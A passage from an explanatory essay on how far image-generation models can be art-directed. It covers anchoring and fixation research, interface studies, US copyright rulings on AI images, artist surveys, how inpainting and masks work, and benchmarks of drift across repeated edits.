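Participants also stopped because of anchoring, in which the first example somebody sees pulls later decisions towards it. The account manager wanted a picture of a customer interaction for staff training but hadn't described the people in it, so the chat model supplied their expressions, apparent demographics and uniforms. After seeing them, the account manager made few substantial changes and said, "I'm just reacting to what it's already created."

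That participant had no firm idea, so accepting the model's suggestion may have done little harm. The marketing manager's case is more worrying. They had enthusiastically described a clay style to match the company's existing graphics, but forgot to put it in the prompt. The model produced an animated style, and the manager worked on that picture for the whole session, noticing the difference only when the researchers pointed it out.

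An earlier experiment measured a related effect, which design researchers call fixation. Wadinambiarachchi, Kelly and colleagues (2024), in *The Effects of Generative AI on Design Fixation and Divergent Thinking*, gave 60 people 20 minutes to sketch as many characters for a chatbot as they could. Everybody first saw an example with 14 distinctive features. Some then worked unaided, some could search Google Images, and some could use Midjourney V4. Two raters who didn't know the purpose of the experiment counted the features that each sketch repeated:

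*fixation score* = *features repeated from the example* / 14

The Midjourney group showed the most fixation. They also produced fewer ideas than the unaided group, and those ideas were less varied and less original. Some moved away from the example but became fixated on Midjourney's pictures instead.

Midjourney V4 was released before the May 2023 experiment, so the quality of its pictures is weak evidence about current models. The effect on people may persist, since newer models produce even more polished pictures. That would weaken the drafts view, which assumes that models are at least good for early ideas. However, *Negotiating Future Visions with AI-Generated Images in Cooperative Design Workshops* (2026) cites research in which people found generated images more inspiring, enjoyable and useful than an ordinary image search. Both findings can be true, because a picture may inspire someone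 and still keep them from developing other ideas.

An art director can guard against anchoring by writing down the requirements before generating anything, then checking every picture against them. Software can help too. *Exploration vs. Fixation* (2025) presents an interface that shows nine small pictures of different ideas before letting the user develop and refine one. A photographer's first frames presumably anchor clients as well, but neither the reComposer study nor the Midjourney experiment compared image models with photographers.

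### Designing by changing and looking

Many designers don't know exactly what they want until they have tried things. Adobe's *You can't describe your way to great design*, an essay by a designer who has spent fifteen years on the company's creative tools, makes this the main objection to prompting. It describes a creative director who, without a plan, lays a texture over a picture, makes the colours cooler, then duplicates a layer and desaturates it to see what happens to the contrast. The essay calls this "chasing a feeling through a hundred small experiments". On a canvas, the designer sees the effect of each change in under a second, whereas prompting requires them to describe the change, wait for the result, and then reword the description.

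The essay argues that instruction editing doesn't solve the problem, because the designer still has to put a visual decision into words and wait for a response. It also objects that once the designer has found a picture worth keeping, that picture is "sealed". *DrawAI* (2026) makes the same technical point about models that accept boxes, sketches and reference images. However precise these controls are, the output is a flattened image, a single grid of pixels in which the watch and the table are no longer separate objects. A Photoshop user can move a watch on its own layer without disturbing the table, because the picture of the table underneath is still there.

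Adobe sells the canvas tools that the essay recommends, so it has an interest in this argument. It has also published the opposite advice in the Adobe Design article on creative direction. But the objection has support outside the company. Wadinambiarachchi, Waycott and Wadley (2026), in *Reviving Reflection-in-Action*, relate it to the theorist Schön's account of design, in which designers draw something, notice what they hadn't intended, and respond with the next line. A polished picture leaves less room for such discoveries than a rough sketch because it makes the idea look settled.

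Their own experiment supports this only weakly. Nine design students created mascots with a tool based on Stable Diffusion 1.5, a very old model, using text prompts, sketches, or sketches with short written tags. They tended to produce more ideas with sketches alone, but the evidence on variety, originality and quality was inconclusive. The students strongly preferred typing, possibly because it took less effort, but their preference still counts against the claim that designers find prompts unnatural.

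People can also experiment with prompts. In *How Creatives Approach GenAI Image Generation*, Liu, Kwan and colleagues (2026) gave 17 artists and hobbyists simple explanations of how image models interpret requests. Some found the explanations helpful but still preferred to experiment, because they felt guidance could limit their creativity. They were learning to use the tools, not working to a client's brief, but they evidently saw typing a prompt and waiting as a way to experiment, even if it is a slow one.

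Professionals who work in teams have another reason to want quick drafts. Kim, Kim and Choi (2026), in *Generative AI as a Mediator in Creator Collaboration*, studied ten writers and ten visual designers in the South Korean games industry through interviews and design sessions. In such teams, a writer describes a character or place, a designer prepares several rough versions, and the two revise them until they agree. The designer works out the details of composition, lighting and texture only after that. Writers complained that they couldn't find reference images that matched what they had in mind, and that the designers' drafts differed from what they intended.

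In the design sessions, writers used ChatGPT-4o and designers used a version of Midjourney the researchers call Alpha. The designers wanted image models to produce rough versions quickly so they and the writers could agree on an idea sooner. Writers were happy to have the model make pictures directly from their text, but designers wanted to control the prompts themselves. One experienced designer said most tools mainly turn text into pictures, but designers have more need to develop pictures they already have. A single game character needs many expressions, poses and outfits. Two other designers wanted models that learn a game's style and work from their own sketches.

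These are mostly requests for better drafts and for help with repetitive variations, but one designer hoped for the reverse of the drafts view. The designer would use their judgement to make rough corrections after the writer's feedback, and the model would turn them into a polished picture. The study records what people wanted from future tools and doesn't test whether a model can do this reliably, so it can't settle which division of labour works better.

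The objection to waiting also applies more to designers than to art directors. The Adobe essay dismisses prompting as a slower way of giving feedback to somebody who isn't in the room, but giving that kind of feedback is a large part of an art director's job. Art directors also wait much less for an image model than for a photographer.

An art director who uses an image model instead of a retoucher loses the retoucher's expertise. The visual designer in the reComposer study said that designers can assume other designers know how to make design choices, whereas image models often made choices that no professional would. The art director therefore has to spell everything out, and at some point it is quicker to edit the image in Photoshop. Another participant said, "I want this very specific thing, [but] it's hard to explain in words."

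### Better interfaces for the same models

Defenders of image models can answer that these complaints are mostly about chat boxes. If users could see the model's assumptions, move objects by hand and leave settled decisions alone, they might get much further with existing models. ReComposer was an attempt to show this. Six of its eight users corrected the model's assumptions in the planner before it drew anything, which addresses anchoring directly. The account manager, for example, made the people in the picture match the workforce. Seven adjusted how closely the model should follow individual cards. The account manager compared existing interfaces to "doing surgery with boxing gloves on", and six users wanted to use ReComposer in their work.

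This is good evidence that people feel more in control when they can see and edit a plan, but weaker evidence that they can finish a job this way. All eight participants worked at one company, used the tool for less than an hour, and gave their opinions to the people who had built it. Li and colleagues acknowledge the narrow sample and the short first encounter, and suggest a longer study of how the tool fits into everyday work. They don't name the model behind the chat interface, so some of the difference might come from the models rather than how people controlled them.

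The researchers also ran reComposer without a user, to check that its long prompts didn't harm the pictures. Gemini 3 Pro Image made the final pictures, once from the original prompt and once from reComposer's plan. On GenAI-Bench, which has 1,600 prompts, the average score for matching the prompt was 0.883 without the plan and 0.884 with it. On the harder Qwen-Image-Bench, which has 1,000 prompts, the score fell from 60.2 to 56.9 out of 100 with the plan.

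Lettering caused many of the new failures. Where the automatic judge checked the accuracy of text, it failed 81 of 355 pictures made from the original prompts and 138 of 297 made from plans. Placeholder words from the preview pictures often appeared in the final ones. A person using reComposer would normally replace these words, so such failures may be less common in practice. But the plan didn't improve the pictures by itself. If the people in the study got better results, their decisions on the cards were the reason.

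ReComposer's cards give users more control over what they ask for than over what the model keeps. Even when a user sets a card to "locked", the software only prompts the image model to follow it as faithfully as possible. The model then redraws the picture, so an approved handshake could still change.

Other interfaces go further by splitting the finished picture into parts. *sketch-plot* (2026) describes an editor for AI-generated academic figures that lets users work on one piece at a time, so a mistake by the model can't spread to the rest. Users can turn a piece into a drawing made of editable shapes and text, then change its wording or colour without using an image model. Expert users preferred editing this way to regenerating the whole figure. Academic figures are an easy case, because boxes and arrows have clear edges and usually no reflections that would also need editing. But the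 experts preferred the same kind of local correction that participants in the reComposer study wanted but didn't have.

Some agencies have already built such controls for photographs and campaign images. According to Adobe, designers at these agencies use ComfyUI, a program that lets users connect separate operations into a chain. The steps might cut out the product, change the light, apply a style and then put the parts together. A technologist then turns the designer's chain into something the rest of the team can run. The essay presents this as a sign that off-the-shelf tools don't meet professionals' needs. The practice also supports the reply, since these teams use image models for more than drafts once they can work on the parts separately. But the essay also says that the chains are expensive and fragile, and that only teams that can afford to build them benefit.

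## The view that prompting is not direction

Some critics think better interfaces won't solve the problem, because somebody who types a request and accepts a picture hasn't directed anything, however good the picture is. They argue that words are the wrong instrument for visual decisions, and that the model, rather than the person writing the prompt, determines the picture. An art director could accept either claim without the other. A model that worked from drawings might still leave most of the picture to chance, and one that followed every word would be no use to somebody who couldn't describe the picture.

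### Putting a picture into words

In an essay in The Conversation, the founder of Playform AI, a platform for making art with AI, argues that language is a barrier for visual artists, who think in pictures and work from memories, photographs and other art but must first put all this into words to write a prompt. The words that work can also be odd, because the models learned from internet captions, which often name the photographer, camera or software but barely describe how the picture looks. Artists therefore have to guess which keywords will produce what they have in mind. The founder expects newer models to offer more control but thinks language will remain a barrier.

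The founder's company also surveyed more than 500 artists and designers who had used tools such as DALL-E, Stable Diffusion and Midjourney. They rated their control over the result between 4 and 5 on a scale from 0 to 10, and half found the pictures interesting but not good enough for their own work. The survey covered an early generation of models, and the company that ran it has a competing product.

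The complaint about keywords is less valid than it used to be. In an older version of its instructions, Midjourney told users to write short, simple sentences and warned that a request for a party with "no cake" would probably produce a cake. The US Copyright Office cites these instructions in a court filing, *Defendants' Response to Plaintiff's Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026). By contrast, Gemini 3 Pro Image followed most of the prohibitions in Cazzaniga's prompts, by his own count.

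The argument is stronger for decisions that have no exact name, such as the curve of a stem or the tilt of a head. A drawing helps with these. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 2* (2025) discusses *Rose Enigma*, by the artist Kris Kashtanova, who gave an image model a hand-drawn illustration and a short prompt for a photorealistic cyborg woman with flowers coming out of her head. The result kept the outline of the mask in the drawing, the positions of the nose, mouth and cheekbones, the arrangement of the stems and rosebuds, and the placement of four leaves, all of which would take a very long prompt to specify. But the model supplied the realistic surfaces of the lips and roses, and the light and shadow in the background.

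Masks and reference images can replace words in some places, so prompting no longer forces everything through language. The criticism is still fair for tools that accept only text.

The same argument would also count against directing a photographer. In the café job, the art director's notes to the photographer were all in words, and rather vague, such as asking for the watch to turn "a little" towards the camera. The photographer could act on this because both were looking at the same frame and the photographer knew what the turn was for. If vague words are good enough between two people, language alone can't explain the trouble with image models.

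### Who decides what the cat looks like

The claim that prompters don't determine the picture has been examined most thoroughly in US copyright law. Copyright protects the particular way somebody expresses an idea, but not the idea itself. The author is whoever turns the idea into something fixed and tangible. In its January 2025 report, the U.S. Copyright Office concluded that, with the technology then generally available, prompts alone don't give a user enough control to be the author of the output.

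The Office tested this on Google's Gemini but did not name the version. It asked for a professional photo of a bespectacled cat in a robe, reading the Sunday newspaper and smoking a pipe, and added terms for fog, lighting and sharpness. The image included the cat, glasses and pipe, but not the "highly detailed wood" in the prompt. Gemini also determined the cat's breed, colouring, pose and expression, and added a human hand holding the newspaper. When the Office ran the same prompt again, the cat looked very different.

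The missing wood and the unspecified breed are different problems. Gemini left out the wood that the prompt asked for, an error newer models may make less often. The prompt didn't specify a breed, so even a model that followed every instruction would have to pick one. A photographer also has to choose details that the brief leaves out, such as the cup or the grain of the table in the café brief, and nobody would say that the art director had therefore failed to direct the picture. An art director needs to be able to settle such details after seeing them, and running one prompt twice can't test that.

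The Office considered revision and rejected it as a basis for authorship. It compared revising a prompt to "re-rolling" dice, which gives the user more pictures to choose from but no more control over any of them. People who sent comments to the Office disagreed about this. The Authors Guild likened repeated prompting to spinning a roulette wheel. Daniel Gervais, a law professor, wrote that someone who goes into a gallery wanting a picture of an elephant at sunset and finds one hasn't painted it. A Christian publishers' association saw no difference between prompting repeatedly and dabbing at a canvas until it looks right. Three other professors, Pamela Samuelson, Christopher Jon Sprigman and Matthew Sag, thought that someone who writes a detailed enough prompt should count as the picture's author if it reflects their original conception.

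An image model can generate a new picture from noise each time, like a fresh spin of a roulette wheel, or edit part of an existing picture, like a painter adding to a canvas. A good local edit leaves most of the picture unchanged. The US Copyright Office recognised this difference when it discussed a Midjourney tool that regenerates a selected region. It wrote that such tools can let users control the selection and placement of individual elements, "unlike prompts alone". Whether the result qualifies for copyright depends on the case.

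The report allows for a different conclusion if later tools give users more control, but adds that software that automatically rewrites prompts could reduce that control. The U.S. Copyright Office's page listing its AI reports, *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence*, showed no revision as of February 2026.

### Thirty-five edits

The Office registered *A Single Piece of American Cheese* the day after it released the report. Kent Keirsey, chief executive of the image-software company Invoke, made the work by starting with a generated picture and changing it piece by piece with inpainting. PetaPixel's *This is the First-Ever AI Image to Be Granted Copyright Protection* (2025) reports roughly 35 edits. Each time, Keirsey decided where to regenerate and which of several results to keep.

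The Copyright Office refused to register Invoke's picture in August 2024. According to Mondaq's *A Landmark Ruling*, the Office reversed its decision after reviewing a video of the process, and said in its letter that the "selection, arrangement, and coordination" of the generated material showed enough human authorship. Invoke had claimed only the selection and arrangement, not the inpainted pieces themselves.

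The registration is weak evidence about control. Keirsey had no client or brief to satisfy, and he was demonstrating his own company's product. Patry Copyright Blog's *Cheese and AI* (2025) points out that the edits took only ten minutes and left the picture looking much the same.

ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *AI generated image received copyright registration based on selection, coordination and arrangement* (2025) accepts that inpainting gives more direct control but objects to making the law depend on it. Users also fill each inpainted region by prompting, so the post argues that the Copyright Office should ask only whether somebody made a minimally creative selection or arrangement, by any means. That may be right as a reading of copyright law, but the mask makes a large practical difference because it confines each unpredictable result to one area. A user who has accepted thirty-four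 edits can make a thirty-fifth without losing them, as long as the software leaves the rest of the image unchanged.

### 624 prompts

In 2022 Jason Allen used Midjourney to make *Théâtre D'opéra Spatial*, which won a state art competition. According to the U.S. Copyright Office's filing of 16 January 2026, he entered prompts at least 624 times and got a grid of four pictures each time. He chose one, had Midjourney produce four variations of it, and picked one of those. He then corrected details in Photoshop and enlarged the picture with other software.

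The Office refused to register the picture as a whole. It offered to consider Allen's own changes if he disclaimed the part Midjourney had generated, but he declined and sued. In *Allen v. Perlmutter*, he argues that the Office applies a double standard, since photographers get copyright even when luck plays a part. The Office replies that a photographer's copyright covers only the photographer's own choices, such as pose, light and angle, and that Midjourney produced nearly all the expression in Allen's picture.

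The filing also says that nothing in the record suggests the first 623 prompts influenced how Midjourney processed the 624th. Allen could accept a whole picture or reject it and try again. This is one side's argument, but it describes the problem with revising by prompt alone well. It omits that Allen had seen hundreds of results by then and presumably wrote better prompts because of them. Still, Midjourney didn't carry over anything he had approved until he asked for variations. Outsiders can't check how well his prompts produced what he wanted, because he refused to disclose them and said it would be like explaining a magic trick.

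*Copyrighting AI and Art* (2026), a law firm's post on IP & Media Law Updates, reports that both sides had finished their written arguments by May 2026. At the end of August, the Artificial Inventor Project's case page, *Allen v Perlmutter*, still listed no ruling. A ruling may have little bearing on directing current models. The court is reviewing whether the Office acted arbitrarily, so the most Allen could win is a new review of his application. The Office's filing also expressly sets aside models released since early 2025 that can edit a picture step by step in plain English, which are the ones an art director would want to use.

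A newer lawsuit is closer to work with reference images. Ankit Sahni took a photograph of a sunset over a building and had AI software render it in the style of Van Gogh's *The Starry Night*. The Office refused to register the result, *Suryast*, because it didn't think Sahni's photograph was clearly visible in the output. It had registered *Rose Enigma*, but limited protection to the visible parts of Kashtanova's drawing. Sahni sued in May 2026, and IP & Media Law Updates says he may have a stronger case than Allen because he started from his own work.

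### Directing without being the author

Under these rules, the art director in the café job probably isn't the author of the photograph either. US courts have held that a person who only describes what a commissioned work should look like is not a joint author. In a dispute over a sculpture, an appeals court found that commissioning the work and giving the sculptor detailed suggestions and directions wasn't enough. Yet art directors do direct photographers, and when the Office finds that a prompt resembles instructions to a commissioned artist, it is describing something much like art direction.

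Somebody who hires an artist can oversee, direct and understand what the artist contributes, but the Office thinks a user can't do this with an image model. This is a claim about practical control, so it should be tested by asking the model for corrections and checking whether the picture gets closer to the brief. An examiner deciding on authorship looks instead at who produced the expression in the finished picture.

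The two tests can produce opposite results. Suppose the art director masks the black strap, asks for a brown one and gets exactly that. The director has complete control over the change, but a single edit is unlikely to qualify for copyright, since the Copyright Office generally refuses to register an arrangement of only two or three elements. Conversely, Keirsey got his registration without showing that he could produce a result specified in advance.

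The legal answer also varies by country, even though a user has the same control over Stable Diffusion in Beijing as in Washington. In 2023, the Beijing Internet Court held that a man who had made a picture with Stable Diffusion was its author, citing the more than 150 prompts he used and his later adjustments.

Authorship still matters to the watch company, because a competitor may be free to copy a picture that has no human author. The company could own other parts of the advertisement, such as original text and a creative layout, just as a film remains protected when its makers use AI-generated backgrounds. The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) noted in March that neither the courts nor the Office had set a clear threshold for how much handwork would protect the picture itself.

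### Artists who won't use image models

Many professional artists never test how much control image generators give them, because they don't use them. Jiang, Taylor and Agnew (2026) surveyed 378 professional visual artists between October 2025 and January 2026 for *How Professional Visual Artists are Negotiating Generative AI in the Workplace*. The Carnegie Mellon University researchers recruited 35 through a convention for professionals and trusted contacts. They found the other 343 online and asked them for evidence of professional work, such as a portfolio. Of the respondents, 88% said they never use image generators, and 92% strongly disliked generative AI.

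One illustrator and designer had tried using image models for still images and short animations, but said the tools "consistently failed to produce useable results". Another artist had experimented with early versions of Midjourney and NightCafe, a similar service, but stopped on learning that their makers had used artists' work without permission. The first artist might return for a better model, but better control wouldn't address the second's objection.

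Clients who discouraged AI typically worried about copyright, quality and reputation, and only quality depends on how well the model follows a brief. A scientific illustrator said that art directors in serious fields immediately blacklist anybody caught with AI art. In those fields, a generated picture would fail the professional standard even if it matched the brief exactly, because the client wouldn't publish it. But about a third of respondents said clients or superiors had encouraged them to use AI, and one 3D artist who doesn't use image generators had received generated pictures from clients as a starting point.

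The survey can't show how many artists refuse on principle and how many gave up because of poor results, because Jiang and colleagues don't count the reasons and an artist may have several. They acknowledge that presenting the survey as a study of AI's effects on the workplace may attract people with strong, negative opinions. Most respondents lived in the United States, Canada or Europe, and the researchers don't claim to represent all professional visual artists. Adobe's much larger survey found creators far more favourable to AI, but Adobe sells AI tools. Neither survey gives a safe estimate for the whole profession or measures how much control AI tools give artists.

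Complaints from people who want to use the tools are more informative on that point. In *Expert Eyes, Machine Hands*, five creative professionals who also teach visual communication each developed a brand for an imaginary energy drink, using mainly ChatGPT-5 and DALL·E. They recorded their screens, kept their prompts and noted where they had to correct something by hand. They liked the tools for brainstorming, and one found the pictures more solid than a sketch he could have made.

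They had much more trouble with details they had already decided on. One asked for a particular red and got a different colour, and his can changed style when he put it into an advertisement. Another wanted thin, minimal lettering, kept getting fat logos, and finally drew the lettering by hand. Five people judging their own work can't establish how often this happens, and OpenAI has released several image models since DALL·E. But at least the failure with the red doesn't support the argument from language, because the designer had found the words for what he wanted and still got a different colour.

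## Can one part be changed while the rest stays the same?

A designer who asks for a red can and gets another colour can ask again, but it is worse if the second attempt gets the red right and changes the can's shape. In the café job, the art director had already approved the handshake but wanted a brown strap and no hanging lamp. Inpainting, which redraws only a selected area, can protect the handshake but leaves the lamp's light on the wall. Redrawing the whole picture can remove that light, though it may also alter the handshake.

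### Inpainting step by step

Inpainting uses the same denoising process as ordinary generation, except that the software keeps putting the original picture back outside the mask. To turn the black strap brown, it works like this:

1. The user marks the strap. The encoder compresses the approved picture into a grid *x*, and the software shrinks the mask to a grid *m* of the same size, with 1 in the cells inside the mask and 0 in the cells outside.
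2. The software starts from a grid of pure noise, *n*.
3. The network predicts a direction from the prompt "brown leather strap", and the software moves the whole grid one step towards a clean picture. This gives a grid *g* with a lower noise level *t*.
4. Outside the mask, the software discards *g* and puts back the original, mixed with noise to the same level:

*new grid* = *m* · *g* + (1 − *m*) · [(1 − *t*) · *x* + *t* · *n*]

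5. The software repeats steps 3 and 4 until *t* reaches 0. The part in square brackets then equals *x*, so every cell outside the mask has its original value again, and the decoder turns the grid into pixels.

Suppose a cell outside the mask holds 0.5 in the original and −1 in the noise. The software sets it to −0.4 at *t* = 0.6, to 0.35 at *t* = 0.1 and to 0.5 at the end. It can't insert the clean original from the start, because the network learned from pictures that each had the same amount of noise throughout.

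The surroundings influence what appears inside the mask, since every patch in a transformer can affect every other. But in the early steps, which determine the large shapes, the surroundings are nearly as noisy as the masked area. The new strap may therefore start at a slightly wrong angle and not quite meet the buckle. Some models trained specifically for inpainting, such as FLUX.1 Fill, reduce this problem by taking the clean picture, with the masked area blanked out, as an extra input at every step.

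### Hard and soft masks

The compressed grid limits how precisely the software can place a mask. Early Stable Diffusion compresses each side of a picture eightfold, so a picture of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels becomes a grid of 128 by 128 cells. If each cell is either inside or outside the mask, the mask's edge can only move in steps of 8 pixels. At 300 pixels per inch, each step is about 0.7 millimetres, enough to include a row of stitching along the strap.

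The decoder also has to rebuild the pixels outside the mask, and it doesn't do so perfectly. Small lettering on the dial can change even though its cells kept their original values. Careful software therefore finishes with a pixel composite, which uses the full-size mask *M* to copy the original pixels back:

*final picture* = *M* · *edited picture* + (1 − *M*) · *original picture*

Wherever *M* is 0, the result matches the original exactly, at least until somebody saves it as a JPEG.

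The composite can leave a seam. Suppose the café wall has a brightness of 200 in the original, on a scale from 0 to 255, and 194 in the edited part. With a hard mask, *M* jumps from 1 to 0 between neighbouring pixels, and a viewer may notice a faint outline on the plain wall. With a soft mask, *M* falls gradually. Over 20 pixels, the six-level difference becomes a slope of 0.3 per pixel, too gentle to see. But every pixel in that band blends the two pictures. If the band crosses a face or a line of lettering, the two versions may not line up, and both will show. A retoucher would therefore keep a soft edge away from anything the client has approved.

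### When a mask is only guidance

Many current editors regenerate the whole picture even when the user supplies a mask, which can surprise people who have used inpainting tools. OpenAI's *Image generation* guide, which covers the GPT-Image-2.5 models, describes masking as "entirely prompt-based" and warns that the model may not follow the mask's exact shape. One reply in *Mask is completely ignored in the image edit api*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, explains that the model redraws the unmasked area as closely as it can, and quotes documentation for an earlier model, gpt-image-1, that contrasts this approach with DALL·E 2.

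The newer GPT-Image-2.6 still can't guarantee that the rest of an image will stay exactly the same. OpenAI's *GPT-Image-2.6 prompting guide* advises users to composite the approved edit into the original if part of the picture must match it pixel for pixel. The user then has to draw a boundary around the edit and hide the seam, much as with inpainting.

The guide also describes a way to mark an object for editing without a mask. The user uploads a transparent overlay with a circle drawn around the object and describes the change in words. In OpenAI's example, a kitchen scene, both GPT-Image-2.6 models turned a striped vase cobalt blue, kept the dried stems in it and removed the circle. The guide advises comparing the rest of the kitchen with the original. For a series of corrections, it recommends making one change per request and repeating the details to preserve each time.

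### Removing the lamp

Suppose the lamp in the café picture is switched on. It brightens the wall around it, puts a highlight on the watch glass, casts a soft shadow beside the cup, and casts warm light on the face of one of the two people shaking hands. The art director draws a hard mask around the lamp and its cord and asks for plain wall in their place.

When a model removes a lamp using a mask, everything outside the mask stays the same, including the light the lamp cast on the wall. Suppose the wall's brightness is 180 in daylight alone and 210 near the lamp. Filling the mask with 180 leaves a dark patch in the shape of the lamp, while filling it with 210 blends in but leaves the wall bright with no visible source. The surrounding wall should be lowered to 180, but the model can't change it because it is outside the mask. The model may even paint another lamp, because bright patches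 of wall like this one usually had a lamp nearby in the training pictures.

A larger mask solves part of the problem. APIYI's *mask editing* page, a vendor's guide to gpt-image-2, advises users to include an object's edges, shadows and reflections in the mask. That would deal with the shadow beside the cup. But to remove all of the lamp's light, the mask would have to cover much of the wall, the watch glass and a face, some of which the art director wanted to protect.

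A whole-picture edit has no such boundary. When asked to remove the lamp and its light, the model can darken the wall, take the highlight off the glass and reduce the warm tint on the face, but it also redraws the face. A slightly different nose might not matter on an anonymous café customer, but it would on a well-known actor or the client's chief executive.

A retoucher could combine the two methods by placing the whole-picture edit on a layer above the original and revealing it through a soft mask only on the wall and table. The face and watch dial would come from the original, and the retoucher would correct the face's colour by hand and paint out the highlight on the dial. This works if the two pictures line up. If the model has shifted the edge of the table by three pixels, the retoucher has to repair that too.

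An unlit lamp or a stain on the tablecloth would be much easier to remove. The strap is somewhere in between, since the art director can mask it both on the table and in the mirror. A mask works well when the user can mark every area the edit affects without including anything that has to stay the same.

### What the makers promise

The main products differ in how users mark an area and in what the makers say about the rest of the picture.

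| Tool | How the user marks the area | What happens to the rest, according to the maker |
|---|---|---|
| Photoshop's Generative Fill | Selection | The new part goes on its own layer, with the original underneath |
| Midjourney's edit model | Selection | Only selected pixels change |
| FLUX 3 Image | Box | Everything untouched stays where it was |
| Ideogram 4.6 Precise Edit | Instruction, with an optional mask | The rest stays untouched, "edit after edit" |
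| GPT-Image-2.6 | Mask or drawn circle | The model may change it, so users should composite if it has to be identical |

Photoshop's layer is probably the most useful of these for a professional. If Generative Fill changes too much, a designer can erase the unwanted part of the new layer and keep the approved picture underneath. The layer doesn't solve the lamp problem, because the lamp's light also falls outside the selection. Adobe is also adding more tools that work from instructions. In August, John (2026) reported one such addition in *Adobe just added a brand new AI-assisted editor to Photoshop*.

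Midjourney claims that repeated edits no longer degrade the picture. That is plausible for pixels the software never changes, but less obvious for an area that the user selects and regenerates five times.

FLUX 3's boxes are harder to classify. According to Runware, users write them into the prompt for edits too, which gives the model a location but doesn't by itself lock the pixels outside the box. If those pixels do stay the same, as Black Forest Labs promises, that could be the result of training, a final composite or both. The company's tool for erasing objects instead takes a mask, which the company describes in its documentation as identifying what to remove. If the tool also removes the object's shadow and reflection, as the company promises for FLUX Erase, it has to change pixels outside a mask drawn tightly around the object. That would work better for the café lamp than a hard mask,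 provided the tool also recognises the glow.

Ideogram made local editing the main selling point of both versions 4.5 and 4.6. Version 4.5 came out around the start of October 2026. gen-ai.news' *Ideogram says its new model can edit part of an image* (2026) says version 4.5 is meant to change one region without altering the others.

For 4.6 there is at least an outside ranking, although the figures here come from Ideogram's own page. Rapidata, a company that runs comparisons of AI models, has a benchmark for editing a picture in several steps. Ideogram reports these scores:

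| Model | Score |
|---|---|
| Ideogram 4.6 | 1,892 ± 32 |
| Ideogram 4.5 | 1,866 ± 30 |
| Seedream 5.5 | 1,805 ± 29 |
| FLUX 3 Image | 1,697 ± 27 |

The ranges for the two Ideogram versions overlap, so the ranking doesn't establish that 4.6 edits better than 4.5. Ideogram 4.6 has a large lead over FLUX 3 Image, 195 points, and would beat it in about three comparisons out of four if the scores work like ordinary Elo scores. But the ranking doesn't measure how often either model alters a face, and a judge may prefer a picture because it carries out the instruction more attractively, not because it preserves more of the original. FLUX 3.1 Image isn't among these four models.

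### Eight edits in a row

More informative measurements exist for slightly older models. In *MTEdit*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested image-editing models on 100 sequences of eight instructions, where each edit started from the result of the previous one. After every edit, a vision-language model, which can answer questions about pictures, compared the new picture with the first one and scored the consistency of the content from 0 to 10, taking into account all the instructions so far. It separately scored how well the latest instruction was carried out.

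| Model | Consistency after 1 edit | After 4 edits | After 8 edits | Image quality after 1 and 8 edits (0–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nano Banana Pro | 9.79 | 9.06 | 7.51 | 4.17, 4.05 |
| Nano Banana 2 | 9.58 | 8.53 | 6.80 | 4.19, 4.20 |
| GPT Image 2 | 8.72 | 7.82 | 5.81 | 4.22, 4.17 |
| Seedream 5.0 Lite | 9.60 | 7.69 | 4.52 | 4.27, 3.75 |
| FLUX.2 klein 9B | 9.19 | 7.53 | 5.43 | 4.15, 4.12 |
| Qwen-Image-MTEdit | 9.54 | 8.82 | 6.42 | 4.23, 4.33 |

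The consistency scores after eight edits probably make the pictures seem worse than they were. If a sequence scored below 6 on either measure, the researchers gave it zero on both for every later edit. They reasoned that a correct edit to the wrong picture isn't a success. That rule makes sense for client work, but the resulting scores don't distinguish gradual drift from sudden failures.

The other score helps to separate them. Nano Banana Pro averaged 8.83 for following the eighth instruction. No sequence can score more than 10, so at least 88% of its sequences must have got that far without failing. Among those, the average consistency was at most

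7.51 / 0.883 ≈ 8.5

which is still well below the 9.79 after one edit. For GPT Image 2, which averaged 7.11 on the eighth instruction, the same calculation gives at most 8.2, compared with 8.72 after one edit. Both models therefore drifted even in the sequences that hadn't failed, though by less than the table suggests.

The image quality scores, which average two automatic measures, hardly changed for most of these models. A picture can evidently stay sharp and clean while its contents change. This is a problem for an art director, because a different but equally sharp face is harder to notice than a blurred one.

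The café job, with its three corrections, falls in the early part of the table. After three edits, Nano Banana Pro scored 9.35 out of 10 and GPT Image 2 scored 8.07. These are respectable scores, but the judge rates overall impressions and doesn't check every marking on a watch dial. The test also leaves out Images 2.5, GPT-Image-2.6, FLUX 3, Ideogram, Midjourney and Photoshop, so it doesn't cover most of the makers' newest promises.

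### How drift builds up

In *Banana100*, Tang, Arunshankar and colleagues (2026) gave Nano Banana Pro a picture, asked for an exact copy, and fed each copy back in for 100 rounds. They also tried other prompts and settings, producing 28,000 images from 13 starting pictures in total. Damage became visible after around five to ten rounds, including noise and distorted detail in areas that no edit had targeted.

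Besides adding noise, the model made more specific errors. In a grid of cartoon faces, the four eye colours became two within five rounds. When the researchers asked for one more apple on a table in each round, the model sometimes stopped at seven, although the summary of its reasoning gave the count as eight. When they asked it to add a different fruit each time, it sometimes replaced an old fruit with the new one. Newly added objects could look fresher than the background, presumably because the model had drawn them only once.

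The researchers left out realistic human faces because the distortions can be disturbing. They also used AI-generated starting pictures, so damage may appear after a different number of edits in photographs. Few clients ask for a hundred corrections, but the damage after five to ten rounds matters in ordinary work. That finding roughly agrees with Cazzaniga's more cautious rule that a third successive edit with the same model needs repair before delivery.

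Automatic checks may not catch the damage. Tang and colleagues tested 23 common measures of image quality and found that only two detected it consistently. BRISQUE, where lower is better, scored a noisy twentieth copy as better (−9.8) than its clean original (34.1). Chen and colleagues used the two reliable measures in their own test, but still saw artefacts in the sky in most models' pictures after eight edits, so even a small drop in score can mean visible damage.

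Comparing pixels can also mislead. *Agent Banana* (2026) describes unedited areas that gradually take on the texture and style the model tends to produce, though each picture looks realistic by itself. For several models, a standard measure of pixel similarity in those areas rose from edit to edit while the picture moved further from the original. This may be because repeated redrawing makes the background changes smaller, which improves the score. That possibility is a good reason to compare the final picture with the approved original, not just with the previous round.

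Researchers have made some progress against drift. Dorfman, Goren and colleagues (2026) argue in *ACEdit* that editing models learn mostly from clean pictures but then have to edit their own slightly damaged output. They trained FLUX.2 klein 9B on sequences of ten of its own edits. A second model received only the clean original and a list of all the edits so far, so it could guide the first model without copying the errors that model had accumulated. Training took about 4.4 hours on one high-end graphics processor.

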